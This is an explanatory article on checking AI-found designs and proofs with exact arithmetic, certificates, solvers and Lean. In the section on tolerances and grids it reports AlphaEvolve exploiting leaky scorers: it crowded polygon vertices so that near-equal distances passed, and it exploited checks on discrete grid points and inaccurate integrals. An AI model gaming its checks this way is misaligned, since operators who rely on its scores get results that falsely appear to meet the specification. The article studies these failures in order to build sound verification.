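The equations assume exact arithmetic, but most programs use floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits and round after each step. Suppose a₁₁ = 1, a₁₂ = 0, b₁₂ = 1 and b₂₂ = 10¹⁷. The ordinary method correctly gives c₁₂ = 1. Strassen's scheme first computes b₁₂ − b₂₂ = 1 − 10¹⁷, which the computer rounds to −10¹⁷. Then p₁ = −10¹⁷ and p₂ = 10¹⁷, so c₁₂ comes out as 0.

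Schemes differ in how much they amplify rounding error. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) compares them by a growth factor, which measures how much the bound on the rounding error grows each time the scheme is applied one level deeper. Each product that contributes to an output entry adds to that entry's total the size of its A-weights times the size of its B-weights times its own weight. The growth factor is the largest of these totals.

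If inputs are measured by their largest entry, the size of a set of weights is the sum of their absolute values. Strassen's c₁₁ uses four products. Two of them multiply a sum or difference of two entries by another and contribute 4 each. The other two multiply a sum or difference of two entries by a single entry and contribute 2 each. The total is 12, compared with 2 for the ordinary method.

The table gives growth factors for a fourfold increase in matrix size. The figures for the two 48-multiplication schemes come from Dumas and colleagues. Strassen's figures are the squares of their one-step figures, and the first row comes from applying the same formula to the ordinary method.

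| Method for 4×4 | Multiplications | Growth, inputs measured by largest entry | Growth, inputs measured by root of summed squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64 | 4 | 4 |
| Strassen, twice | 49 | 144 | 47 |
| First rational scheme | 48 | 288 | 38 |
| 2026 scheme | 48 | 148 | 25 |

Which fast scheme has the best guarantee depends on how you measure the inputs. The guarantees are worst-case bounds, so Dumas and colleagues also used the schemes to multiply random matrices with normally distributed entries. In these tests, the ranking matched the last column, and the 2026 scheme was almost always the most accurate of the fast ones.

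A choice of U, V and W turns one rational scheme into the other, and both satisfy all 4,096 equations, so the exact check cannot distinguish them. If the operator cares about precision, her specification needs a limit on the error for typical inputs, and she has to measure that error in the arithmetic she will use.

### Twelve spheres, then 593

A check is especially simple when the coordinates are whole numbers. For example, the permutations of (±1, ±1, 0) give 12 points in three dimensions, because there are three places for the zero and four choices of sign. Every point has squared length 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.

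For two different points x and y, the squared distance is 2 + 2 − 2(x·y), where x·y is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. If the zeros are in the same place, x·y is 0 or −2. If they are in different places, only one coordinate is nonzero in both points, and x·y is 1 or −1. So x·y is at most 1, and the squared distance is at least 2.

We can place a sphere of radius √2/2 at each of the 12 points and another at the origin. The outer centres are √2 from the origin, so the outer spheres touch the central one. The outer centres are also at least √2 from each other, so no spheres overlap. Scaling everything up by √2 makes every radius 1, which shows that 12 unit spheres can touch another unit sphere without overlapping. A program can confirm this without calculating a square root by comparing squared distances, which are whole numbers before the scaling.

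AlphaEvolve's 593 spheres in 11 dimensions need the same comparison on longer lists of coordinates, but the search did not work with whole numbers. Georgiev and colleagues describe a scorer that placed every outer centre at distance 2 from the origin and added a penalty of 2 − d for each pair of centres at a distance d below 2. A valid arrangement has a total penalty of zero, but in floating-point arithmetic the search often ends with a total slightly above zero. Even a total of 10⁻²⁰ could mean that two spheres overlap by 10⁻²⁰, which the specification forbids. Georgiev and colleagues report that when the total was below about 10⁻²⁰, they could prove by simple mathematics that the arrangement could be turned into an exact one.

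If the arrangement has a little slack, the operator can multiply the coordinates by a large number, round them to whole numbers and check those. Rounding gives the points slightly different lengths, but a short argument deals with that. Let M be the greatest length of any point, and suppose that every two points are at least M apart. For points x and y with |x| ≤ |y| ≤ M,

|x|² + |y|² − 2(x·y) ≥ M² ≥ |y|²,

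so x·y is at most |x|²/2, which is at most |x||y|/2. The angle between the two points, seen from the origin, is therefore at least 60 degrees. She can move each centre along its own direction to distance 2, and the unit spheres there will not overlap. All she has to compute exactly is the smallest squared distance and the largest squared length.

Rounding fails for an arrangement with no slack. The 12-point arrangement has 24 pairs that touch exactly, and rounding its unit-sphere coordinates to decimals could make some of those pairs overlap. The arrangement passes the exact check because somebody chose whole-number coordinates, which need no rounding.

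As of December 2025, 593 was the best lower bound that Georgiev and colleagues listed for 11 dimensions, against an upper bound of 868.

### How tolerances and grids let false solutions through

Scorers often accept numbers as equal if they differ by less than some tolerance, which is dangerous when a search can choose the numbers. Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for a counterexample, a convex polygon where every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. Terence Tao's post *math discovery at scale* (2025) explains that their first scorer accepted distances that agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve quickly found that it could put many of the points in almost the same place, so that their distances from a given vertex were close enough to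 be accepted as equal.

If four vertices all lie within 10⁻¹² of one another, then by the triangle inequality their distances from any other vertex differ by at most 10⁻¹². A check with a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ counts those distances as equal, so the design scores well. Tightening the tolerance to 10⁻¹³ doesn't fix this, because the search can move the vertices closer still, until the computer can no longer distinguish them.

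Georgiev and colleagues changed the score by fixing the polygon's diameter at 1 and dividing each vertex's error by the square of the shortest side. Crowding the points together then made the score worse unless the error shrank even faster. The search found polygons where every vertex has three others equidistant from it, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none where every vertex has four. The new score guided the search better, but it was still computed in floating point, so if the search had found a polygon with four, someone would have had to prove the distances exactly equal.

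Grids cause a related problem. Many specifications require a function to be positive everywhere on an interval, but a scorer can evaluate it at only finitely many points. For example, f(x) = (x − 0.51)(x − 0.59) is positive at all eleven grid points 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, where its smallest value is 0.0009, at 0.5 and 0.6. But it is negative everywhere between 0.51 and 0.59, and f(0.55) = −0.0016. Georgiev and colleagues call a scorer with this sort of gap "leaky", and list positivity checked at discrete points among the loopholes that AlphaEvolve exploited.

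The first problem they attempted went wrong in a similar way. The score depended on an integral, which the scorer estimated numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always ended up with a highly irregular function whose integral was estimated so inaccurately that the score was impossibly high. They write that they would now restrict the search to step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed number of equal intervals. The integral of a step function is a finite sum. The quantity in that problem, the overlap of the function with a shifted copy of itself, then varies linearly between shifts by a whole number of steps. Its minimum must be at one of those shifts or at an end of the allowed range, so checking finitely many points is enough to find it.

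A scorer can sample points in time. The moving sofa problem is to find the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor. A scorer that checked the sofa only at certain moments would let it cut through the wall at other times. Tao and his co-authors therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor at all times. With that scorer, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known sofa.

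A formula can match a number to many digits and still be wrong. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a set of 113 mostly unsolved problems, many of which ask for an exact formula for a number known only numerically. Its checker accepts a formula that matches up to 20 digits of the reference value, but Wang and colleagues call such a match a high-confidence conjecture until someone proves it. For example, e^(π√163) begins 262,537,412,640,768,743.9999999999992, so a comparison to 20 significant digits would wrongly accept it as the whole number ending in 744.

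They give the model at most five significant figures of the target in the prompt, which makes it much harder to fit a formula to the digits. An operator can copy this precaution. No such doubt arises for their construction problems, because the checker tests every required property of the object.

### Exact numbers, intervals and a second program

The simplest way to avoid rounding errors is to use whole numbers or fractions, which the computer can store exactly. A fraction is a pair of whole numbers, and adding or multiplying fractions gives another fraction, so the computer can test whether two results are exactly equal. This is slower, because the whole numbers get longer during the calculation. On a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, Georgiev and colleagues tried both a fast floating-point scorer, which they describe as leaky, and a slower one that used rational arithmetic.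 An operator can let the search use the fast scorer as long as she uses the exact one for the acceptance test.

Requiring fractions can also exclude valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues wanted arrangements of points and lines with as many points on lines as possible. They restricted the points to whole-number coordinates and the lines to rational slopes so that a program could decide exactly whether a point was on a line. They note that some arrangements cannot exist on such a grid. An equilateral triangle can't either. For these cases, the operator needs software that handles square roots and other algebraic numbers symbolically.

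Interval arithmetic suits conditions that must hold over a whole range. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up at every step so that the true value stays between them. For the same f(x) = (x − 0.51)(x − 0.59), let x be anywhere in [0.6, 0.7]. The first factor is in [0.09, 0.19] and the second in [0.01, 0.11], so the product is in [0.0009, 0.0209]. This single calculation proves that f is positive throughout the interval. For x in [0.5, 0.6], the factors are in [−0.01, 0.09] and [−0.09, 0.01], and the product is in [−0.0081, 0.0009]. These bounds allow both signs, so the program splits the interval and tries again. On [0.54, 0.56] it finds that f is between −0.0025 and −0.0009, which proves that f is negative there and the condition is false.

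The bounds from interval arithmetic are often wider than necessary. If x is in [0, 1], interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−1, 1], because it treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated. Splitting the range usually helps but takes more computing. Interval arithmetic can prove that two distances differ, but it can't prove on its own that they are equal. When Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for seven infinite cylinders of equal radius that all touch one another, it reduced the total error to about 10⁻²³. They describe this as the stage where a rigorous proof could begin, using methods that other mathematicians had already applied to the problem. With eight cylinders, the error never fell below 0.003.

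Exact arithmetic does not help if the program calculates the wrong thing. Someone who has not looked at the scorer should therefore write a second checker from the specification, preferably in another language. If both programs use the same library, or their writers misread the specification in the same way, the programs can agree and both be wrong. For a problem about overlapping triangles, Georgiev and colleagues computed areas with a geometry library and then estimated them again from first principles by sampling points. Sampling is much less precise, but it would expose a gross error in the library or in how they called it.

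She should also test each checker on known objects, as she did with the scorer. A matrix checker has to accept Strassen's scheme and reject the same scheme with one sign changed. If the checker mixes up the rows and columns of C, it will reject Strassen's scheme, and she will find the mistake before it leads her to discard a good result.

### Certificates

In all these examples, the returned object contains everything the check needs. Other results need extra data. If a program says that the greatest common divisor of 240 and 46 is 2, anyone can divide and see that 2 is a common divisor. That it is the greatest is less obvious. Suppose the program also returns the numbers −9 and 47, with the claim that

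−9 × 240 + 47 × 46 = 2.

Since 240 × (−9) + 46 × 47 = 2, any number that divides both 240 and 46 must also divide 2, so no common divisor can be greater than 2. The pair (−9, 47) is a certificate, extra data that lets a simple program confirm the answer.

Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn, Stefan Näher and Pascal Schweitzer call an algorithm certifying if it returns a certificate with every answer. The algorithm can be long and full of bugs. A bug may produce a wrong answer or a useless certificate, but any answer that passes the check is right. The operator has to trust only the checker, which here does one line of arithmetic, and the short argument that a valid certificate proves the answer right.

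Searches can sometimes look for a certificate, which, unlike an arrangement of spheres, can prove that nothing better exists. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies showed that a function can prove an upper limit on how densely equal spheres fill a space. The function must be zero or negative at every point beyond a certain distance, and its Fourier transform must never be negative. AlphaEvolve searched for such functions. Both conditions apply at infinitely many points, and a function that breaks either one between two grid points proves nothing, so Georgiev and colleagues had to use extended precision and rational arithmetic in the scorer.

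A search usually returns no certificate unless it was designed to produce one. Asking for one in the specification is worthwhile because adding it later may be as hard as solving the original problem. If the certificate must be a full logical proof, the operator needs formal proof tools.

### A search that sped up its own checker

Sometimes an exact check exists but is too slow to run on every candidate. In the MAX-4-CUT problem, the goal is to divide the nodes of a network into four groups so that as many connections as possible run between different groups. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody expects a fast method that always finds the best division. Researchers had also proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee even 98.83% of the maximum number of connections between groups. *AI as a research partner* (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025) describes how AlphaEvolve helped lower that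 figure to 98.7%.

Such proofs depend on a gadget, a small network that translates a piece of one hard problem into a piece of another. The rest of the proof is a fixed framework that works with any valid gadget, so a better gadget immediately gives a stronger theorem. AlphaEvolve's gadget has 19 nodes, and some of its connections have 1,429 times the weight of others.

To score a gadget, a program has to solve the division problem for it. There are 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion, ways to assign 19 nodes to four groups. According to *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025), the technical paper on this work, brute-force scoring already slowed the search significantly at 11 nodes on the easier three-group version, and existing solvers were unlikely to help. The researchers therefore had AlphaEvolve improve the checker too. It started from a simple brute-force program and scored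 each new version on speed and correctness, using networks generated by 20 random models. The resulting checker was 10,000 times as fast as brute force at 14 nodes. At 19 nodes, it was also 10,000 times as fast as a brute-force program the researchers had already sped up.

A checker produced this way is itself an unexplained design. It gave correct answers on the networks in its test set, but it skips most of the divisions, and a mistake in its rule for skipping them might show up only on unusual networks. A search for gadgets produces unusual networks, and if the checker overrated some of them, the search would select those.

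Nagda and colleagues dealt with this by verifying the final gadgets with the original brute-force algorithm. If the fast checker takes one second on a gadget, a checker 10,000 times slower takes under three hours, which is practical for a final gadget but not for thousands of candidates. Because of this last check, an error in the fast checker could not have put a false gadget into the theorem, though it could have made the search discard a better one.

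## Proving by machine that a design meets its specification

Recalculation is enough to check a finite object, but a circuit or a program has to be right for every input it might receive. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and a machine that tried a billion per second would need about 10²² years to try them all. A proof covers every input at once because it is based on the design's structure.

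### Searching for an input where two circuits disagree

Suppose the old circuit computes (a AND b) OR (a AND c) with three gates, and a search returns a AND (b OR c), which needs only two. Call their outputs f and g. The operator wants to know whether f equals g for all values of a, b and c.

To compare two circuits, an engineer feeds the same inputs to both and connects their outputs to an XOR gate, which outputs 1 exactly when its two inputs differ. If no input to the circuits can make the XOR gate output 1, the circuits are equivalent. Engineers call this equivalence checking.

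To find out whether the final output can be 1, she uses a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that takes a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, called clauses, and looks for values that satisfy all of them. Each wire becomes a variable and each gate becomes a few clauses. For example, if r is the output of b OR c, then the gate g = a AND r becomes three clauses: "g is 0 or a is 1", "g is 0 or r is 1", and "g is 1 or a is 0 or r is 0". The six gates of the joined circuit give 19 clauses, and a twentieth requires the final output to be 1.

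For a AND (b OR c), the solver reports that the clauses have no solution, so the two circuits agree on every input. If the search had returned a OR (b AND c) instead, the solver would find a solution such as a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0. The old circuit outputs 0 on that input and the new one outputs 1, which she can confirm by hand.

With three inputs, she could have tried all eight combinations. On larger circuits, the solver saves time by ruling out many combinations at once. For instance, once it sets a = 0, both outputs are 0 whatever b and c are. But nobody knows a method that is fast on every set of clauses, and practical tools depend heavily on similarities between the two circuits. They look for internal wires that always carry the same value in both circuits, prove them equal, and work towards the outputs.

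A lightly edited circuit has many internal wires that compute the same function as wires in the reference circuit, whereas a circuit that a search built from nothing may have almost none. A plain SAT solver can fail to prove that two multipliers of modest width are equivalent if their internal structures differ enough. The freedom that lets a search find a strange design therefore also makes the design harder to prove correct. The arithmetic circuit that AlphaEvolve proposed for Google's chips was an easier kind of case because it rewrote an existing circuit to remove unnecessary bits. Google DeepMind's announcement reports that the proposal had to pass verification that it still computed the right function.

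### Checking a solver's "no"

SAT solvers are long, heavily optimised programs, and they have bugs. If a solver returns an input on which two circuits disagree, the operator can check the answer by running both circuits on that input. She cannot check in this way a report that no such input exists, so modern solvers can write a proof log, which is a certificate for that negative answer.

A log for the two circuits above needs only four lines, each about any input that would make the final gate output 1:

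1. a = 1
2. b = 0
3. c = 0
4. contradiction

A checker tests each line by assuming the opposite and following the forced consequences. For line 1 it assumes a = 0. Both circuits then output 0, but the final gate outputs 1 only if they differ, so a must be 1. For line 2 it assumes b = 1. With a = 1, both circuits output 1, so b must be 0. Line 3 works the same way with c. That leaves only a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0, where both circuits output 0, so no input makes them differ.

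The checker doesn't have to search for the lines of the proof as the solver did, so it can be short enough for a person to read or to prove correct. Only the checker has to be trusted, so the solver can be as complicated as needed.

In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used this method on a very large scale. They asked how far one can colour the numbers 1, 2, 3, ... red or blue without giving all three members of any Pythagorean triple the same colour. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Each triple becomes two clauses, one requiring a red member and the other a blue member. They found a colouring for the numbers up to 7,824. For the numbers up to 7,825, their solver ran on 800 processor cores for about two days and reported that no colouring exists.

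The proof log for that answer took up almost 200 terabytes, but anyone can rebuild it from a published 68-gigabyte file. No person will read the log, and it gives little idea of why the limit is 7,825. But a program can check it line by line, and that is enough to establish the answer.

The log establishes the answer only for the clauses. If the researchers had left out a triple when they wrote the clauses, or simplified them wrongly, checking the log would not have revealed the mistake. Luís Cruz-Filipe, João Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp later ruled out such mistakes. They stated the colouring problem itself in Coq, a proof assistant, and proved there that the clauses and simplifications represent it correctly. They checked the logged proof with a program that they had also proved correct.

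### Comparing code before and after optimisation

For code, the corresponding method is translation validation, which Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman introduced in 1998. A tool checks each translation against the program it came from, which avoids having to prove that the compiler translates every program correctly. This suits a search that gives no reasons, since the tool needs only the old code and the new code.

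In 2021, Nuno Lopes, Juneyoung Lee and colleagues described Alive2, a tool they built for the widely used compiler framework LLVM. Alive2 turns the old and new versions of a piece of code into formulas, then uses a solver that handles arithmetic to search for an input on which the new version does something the old version does not allow.

A replacement has to do only what the old code allows, which is a weaker requirement than doing exactly what the old code does. Suppose an optimiser replaces the test x + 1 > x with "true". If x is a signed 8-bit number and the arithmetic wraps round, the solver finds the counterexample x = 127, where 127 + 1 gives −128 and the original test is false. But C leaves signed overflow undefined, so a compiler may assume that it never happens. Under that rule, the same replacement is correct. The operator has to decide which rule her old code follows before the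 solver can give a useful answer.

Lopes and colleagues found 47 new bugs when they ran Alive2 on LLVM's unit tests. Their work also led to eight corrections to the LLVM Language Reference, which defines what the code means.

Alive2 handles a loop by writing out its passes up to a limit, so with a limit of eight it misses a fault that first appears on the ninth pass. A proof for any number of passes needs an invariant, a statement that holds before the first pass and that each pass preserves. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the invariant is that the stored value is the largest of the numbers read so far. Once the program has read the whole list, this is the same as the specification. Invariants for real programs can be very hard to find, and a search that returns only code does not supply them.

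Rounding causes a different problem. Faster numerical code found by a search often adds numbers in a new order, which can change the rounded results, as Strassen's method did compared with the ordinary one. A strict comparison would reject the new code even if the operator would accept its answers. She has to specify a bound on the error instead, which is harder to prove.

CryptOpt, which Joel Kuepper and colleagues presented in 2023, combines an unexplained search with a full proof. It makes random changes to machine-level code for cryptographic arithmetic, times each version on the actual processor, and keeps the faster ones. A checker that the researchers had proved correct in Coq then proves that the final version gives the same answers as the original mathematical program on every input. The researchers obtained the fastest known arithmetic for two important elliptic curves on recent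 Intel processors, though the speed is only measured and may change on another processor.

### Lean and its kernel

Solvers suit questions that reduce to many simple cases. Proving a claim about all primes, or about programs of any length, usually requires definitions, induction and earlier theorems. For such claims, a mathematician can use a proof assistant such as Lean. She writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in Lean's language. Lean breaks the proof into elementary inferences, and a small program called the kernel checks each one.

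The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a mathematician or a language model wrote it. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a post on the blog of the software company noze, gives a useful account of what people still have to check.

Reviewers have to check a proof's axioms and look for shortcuts. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, rests on three standard axioms. A file can declare more, and these may assume what the file appears to prove. The placeholder "sorry" lets Lean accept an unproved step with a warning, which leaves everything built on that step unproved too. The command "native_decide" hands part of the work to the compiler, a far larger program to trust than the kernel. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem on request, so both checks take minutes.

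Checking the statement takes longer than checking the proof. Lean's kernel confirms that the proof establishes the statement as written, but a person has to judge whether the statement matches what its author meant. This can be tricky because a formula copied from a textbook can mean something different in Lean. For example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero gives 0 instead of an error.

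### Kakeya sets in three, four and five dimensions

To get a proof for AlphaEvolve's recipe for three-dimensional Kakeya sets, Georgiev and colleagues gave the program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, and asked it for a formula for the size of the sets. They compared the formula with sizes they had computed for several primes. For p = 5, for instance, the set has 36 points with a nonzero first coordinate and 17 with a first coordinate of zero, and the total of 53 matches the formula.

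Agreement at several primes gave the researchers some confidence in Deep Think's proof, but a faulty proof can end in a correct formula. So they had another Google system, AlphaProof, turn the argument into a complete Lean proof. After a Lean user noticed many steps that looked redundant, Eric Wieser of Google DeepMind explained to users that, as he understood it, the goal was to make sure the argument was correct, and nobody had tidied the proof for human readers.

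This worked because the argument, though long, was fairly elementary, and Mathlib already contained everything it used. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. Comparing sizes did not help either, because the claimed size was ⅛p⁴ + (19/32)p³ + (11/16)p², plus an error of at most some constant times p^(3/2). Nobody had a value for the constant, so no count at a particular prime could contradict the claim. Georgiev and colleagues had to check the four-dimensional proof by hand, and they did the same in five dimensions.

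The same search produced the recipe in all three cases. Whether a machine could certify it depended on the mathematics behind it, which the operator could not have known when she started the search.

### OpenAI's ten results and 722 manuscripts

Less than a year later, AI systems were formalising much harder arguments. OpenAI had seen the need for this in February 2026, when it posted its attempts at a set of research problems. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warned that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. After experts criticised one attempt that had first seemed likely to be right, OpenAI had to reassess it.

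On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on long-standing open problems, each with a Lean proof. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its Astra model produced the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised each argument. OpenAI takes responsibility for their correctness. noze found no "sorry", no extra axioms and no "native_decide" in the ten main files. The repository lists the 12 main formal statements, so a reader checking the translation can start with those instead of the 249-page manuscript.

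In a blog post with the same title as the announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it tried without success. That number matters a great deal for judging the model, but it doesn't affect the theorems, because failed attempts on other problems cannot make a checked proof wrong.

Independent review so far is favourable but patchy. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 assessments of individual chapters that their own review project had collected, and found no confirmed error in any main result. Three chapters had only one assessment each. Later work by others supports some conclusions more directly. For example, Shuoxing Zhou independently disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, though with a single pair of groups,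 whereas OpenAI claims an infinite family.

One objection in the review project was mistaken because the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol. This turned the probability of losing into the probability of winning, so a reviewer reasonably thought that OpenAI had written a condition in the chapter on quantum games the wrong way round.

The most serious reservation came from a reviewer who asked for major revision of the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture because several analytic steps were too compressed to check. That result also has a Lean proof, so if the formal statement matches the conjecture and Lean's kernel accepts the proof, the theorem holds even if nobody can follow the written version. A mathematician who wants to reuse the method still needs those steps written out in full.

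On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. These came with much less checking. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised another 14. A kernel would have rejected an inference that relied on the wrong sign.

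Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, according to the repository, about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only one had been formally verified in Lean.

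A result labelled "formalised" still needs checking. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) surveyed 38 of the most prominent families with the help of AI models. The survey labelled the main result as formalised in 19 families, and only a supporting or related result in five others. For instance, the Lean proof for a claim about Hilbert's sixteenth problem covers only one special class of equations. Xie read the Lean files but did not compile them, so the labels describe what the files appear to contain.

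Unformalised results can also depend on one another. The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers has no Lean proof and relies on another OpenAI manuscript that also lacks one. An error in the second manuscript would undermine the first, as happened with the three withdrawn manuscripts. An operator who receives a batch like this should trace what each result depends on before relying on any of them.

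### When the statement is wrong

Critics of formal proof argue that it moves the risk of error into the specification rather than removing it. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list provably meets it, much as a three-transaction schedule satisfied the throughput scorer. If the operator forgets to require that the output contain the same items as the input, the kernel will not detect the omission.

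This happened with Erdős problem 124 in late 2025. The problem starts with several different whole numbers of at least 3, called bases, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The problem is to determine whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once. Boris Alexeev gave a Lean version of the problem to Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, and it returned a proof that Lean accepted.

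The proof was surprisingly easy. It uses induction on the powers in increasing order. Suppose the next power is N. For any base d, the earlier powers add up to at least (N − 1)/(d − 1), by the geometric sum formula. Over all the bases, the total is at least N − 1. So if the earlier powers can make every number up to their total, adding N leaves no gap, and by induction the powers make every whole number.

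The argument starts from the number 1, which is the zeroth power of every base. In a 1996 paper, Stefan Burr, Paul Erdős, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Li asked a harder question that excludes 1 and requires the bases to have no common factor. Erdős later restated the problem without these conditions, and this easier version reached the website from which people took the problem. The argument fails without the 1s, because the smallest power of 3, 4 or 7 is then 3, and nothing can fill the gap below it.

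The Lean statement had a separate mistake. It came from Formal Conjectures, a Google DeepMind collection, and required the fractions to add up to exactly 1, although the comment beside it correctly had "at least 1". The bases 3, 4 and 5 give 13/12, so the formal statement did not cover them. Alexeev noticed this, and Aristotle proved the corrected statement too, with Lean correctly checking each proof against the statement it was given.

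Such mistakes are common. In 2025, Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh reported that the formal and informal versions differed for more than half of the 488 competition problems in miniF2F, a standard set for testing theorem-proving systems. Trying to prove a formal statement is one of the best ways to find out that it is wrong, but formal statements tend to get little such use before someone relies on them. *Formalization of Erdős problems* counted about 240 Erdős problems with a statement in Lean but only 17 with a formalised solution.

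Defenders reply that a statement is usually much shorter than the design or proof it covers. A mathematician in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* says that, given a machine-checked proof, she would only need to understand the technical terms in the theorem. For example, one of OpenAI's October results states that you cannot colour the plane with five colours so that any two points at distance 1 get different colours. A non-mathematician can understand that sentence, while the Lean proof runs to about 24,500 lines.

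The reply is correct but incomplete, and it applies to the Erdős case too. The wrong equals sign was in a short statement where people could find it, and one person did. The missing condition was harder to spot because the Lean version matched the website, and only the 1996 paper gave the other question.

Reading the statement to check it works less well when a short statement rests on long definitions. A theorem about the solutions of an equation in physics may need pages to define what counts as a solution, and the reader has to check every page. For some designs, the specification is about as long as the design itself. The LLVM reference needed eight corrections after years of expert use, so an operator can't assume that she would catch every error by reading a manual that size. In OpenAI's proof of a result about computer memory, the names in the Lean files are obfuscated, which makes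 even the definitions hard to read.

She can test a formal statement much as she tested the scorer, by proving that a known good design satisfies it and that worthless ones, such as the program that returns an empty list, do not. She should also prove that its conditions can all hold at once, since anything can be proved from contradictory conditions. Testing the Lean version of the Erdős problem on bases 3, 4 and 5 would have exposed its mistake. If a half-page proof then solves a problem that experts have worked on for decades, she should go back to the problem's original source.

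### What is within reach

The table gives a rough guide to what an operator can expect to prove in late 2026.

| Design | What a proof can cover | What usually gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit without memory | agreement with a reference circuit on every input | unfamiliar internal structure, especially in multipliers |
| Short code for whole numbers | agreement with the original code on every input | loops with no known limit |
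| Numerical code | a bound on the error | rounding in long calculations |
| Mathematical recipe | correctness at every size | theory that the proof library lacks |
| Neural network | limits on the output, for small networks | size |
| Antenna, molecule or mechanical part | facts about the equations that model it | the difference between the model and the object |

Cryptographic code is particularly well suited to machine proof because it is short, works with whole numbers and has an exact mathematical definition. Lean FRO, which develops Lean, notes a July 2026 Microsoft Research report on using Lean to verify algorithms in SymCrypt, a cryptographic library in production use.

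The time needed to formalise mathematics has fallen quickly. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that when OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, it said its model had spent about 88 hours on the solution and another 17 formalising and verifying it. If other results follow that pattern, an operator with access to such a model can reasonably ask for a formal proof along with the design, provided she reads the statement being proved herself.

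Neural networks remain much harder to verify. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved limits on the outputs of networks with 300 hidden units, which other engineers had built for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. Researchers have since verified properties of much larger networks, but usually only for small changes to particular inputs. Language models with billions of weights are far beyond these methods, and nobody can write a formula that defines a good answer.

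For physical designs, a bigger obstacle than size is that the manufactured object differs from the one in the proof. An operator could in principle use Maxwell's equations to prove that one of the radio-chip layouts from Sengupta's group has the required response, but the proof would assume exactly known materials and perfect edges, which a factory will not produce. Proofs about software that depends on its surroundings have a similar limit. The operator could prove that a scheduling rule never gives a machine more jobs than its memory can hold, but not that next year's jobs will be enough like this year's for the rule to save anything.

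## Testing when no proof is available

To find out how much a scheduling rule saves on real jobs, the operator has to run it on some jobs and measure the result. The measurement is noisy because one sample of jobs may suit the rule better than another, and machines vary in speed from run to run. If she had picked the rule before measuring, the noise would be as likely to lower its score as to raise it. But a search returns the candidate with the highest score, and a candidate is more likely to be returned if noise has raised its score.

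### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose 8,000 candidates are all as good as the baseline, and each measurement has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1%. The largest of 8,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.8 standard deviations above the mean, so selection bias will make the top-scoring candidate seem about 3.8% better than the baseline.

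*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. Its simplest example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. The highest estimate is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high. The bias grows slowly with the number of options, to about 2.0 standard deviations for 30 options, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million.

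The bias is largest when the candidates are equally good. It shrinks as their true values move apart, because a candidate that is far better than the rest will usually win despite the noise. Smith and Winkler confirmed this in a 2007 correction, which revised some of their figures after an error in a simulation. The bias is also smaller when many candidates are near copies of one another, as in an evolutionary search, because the scores of near copies tend to have similar errors.

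If the operator knows roughly how much the candidates differ, she can correct the winning score. Let the true values t be normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation τ. She sees only y = t + e, where the noise e has mean zero and standard deviation σ.

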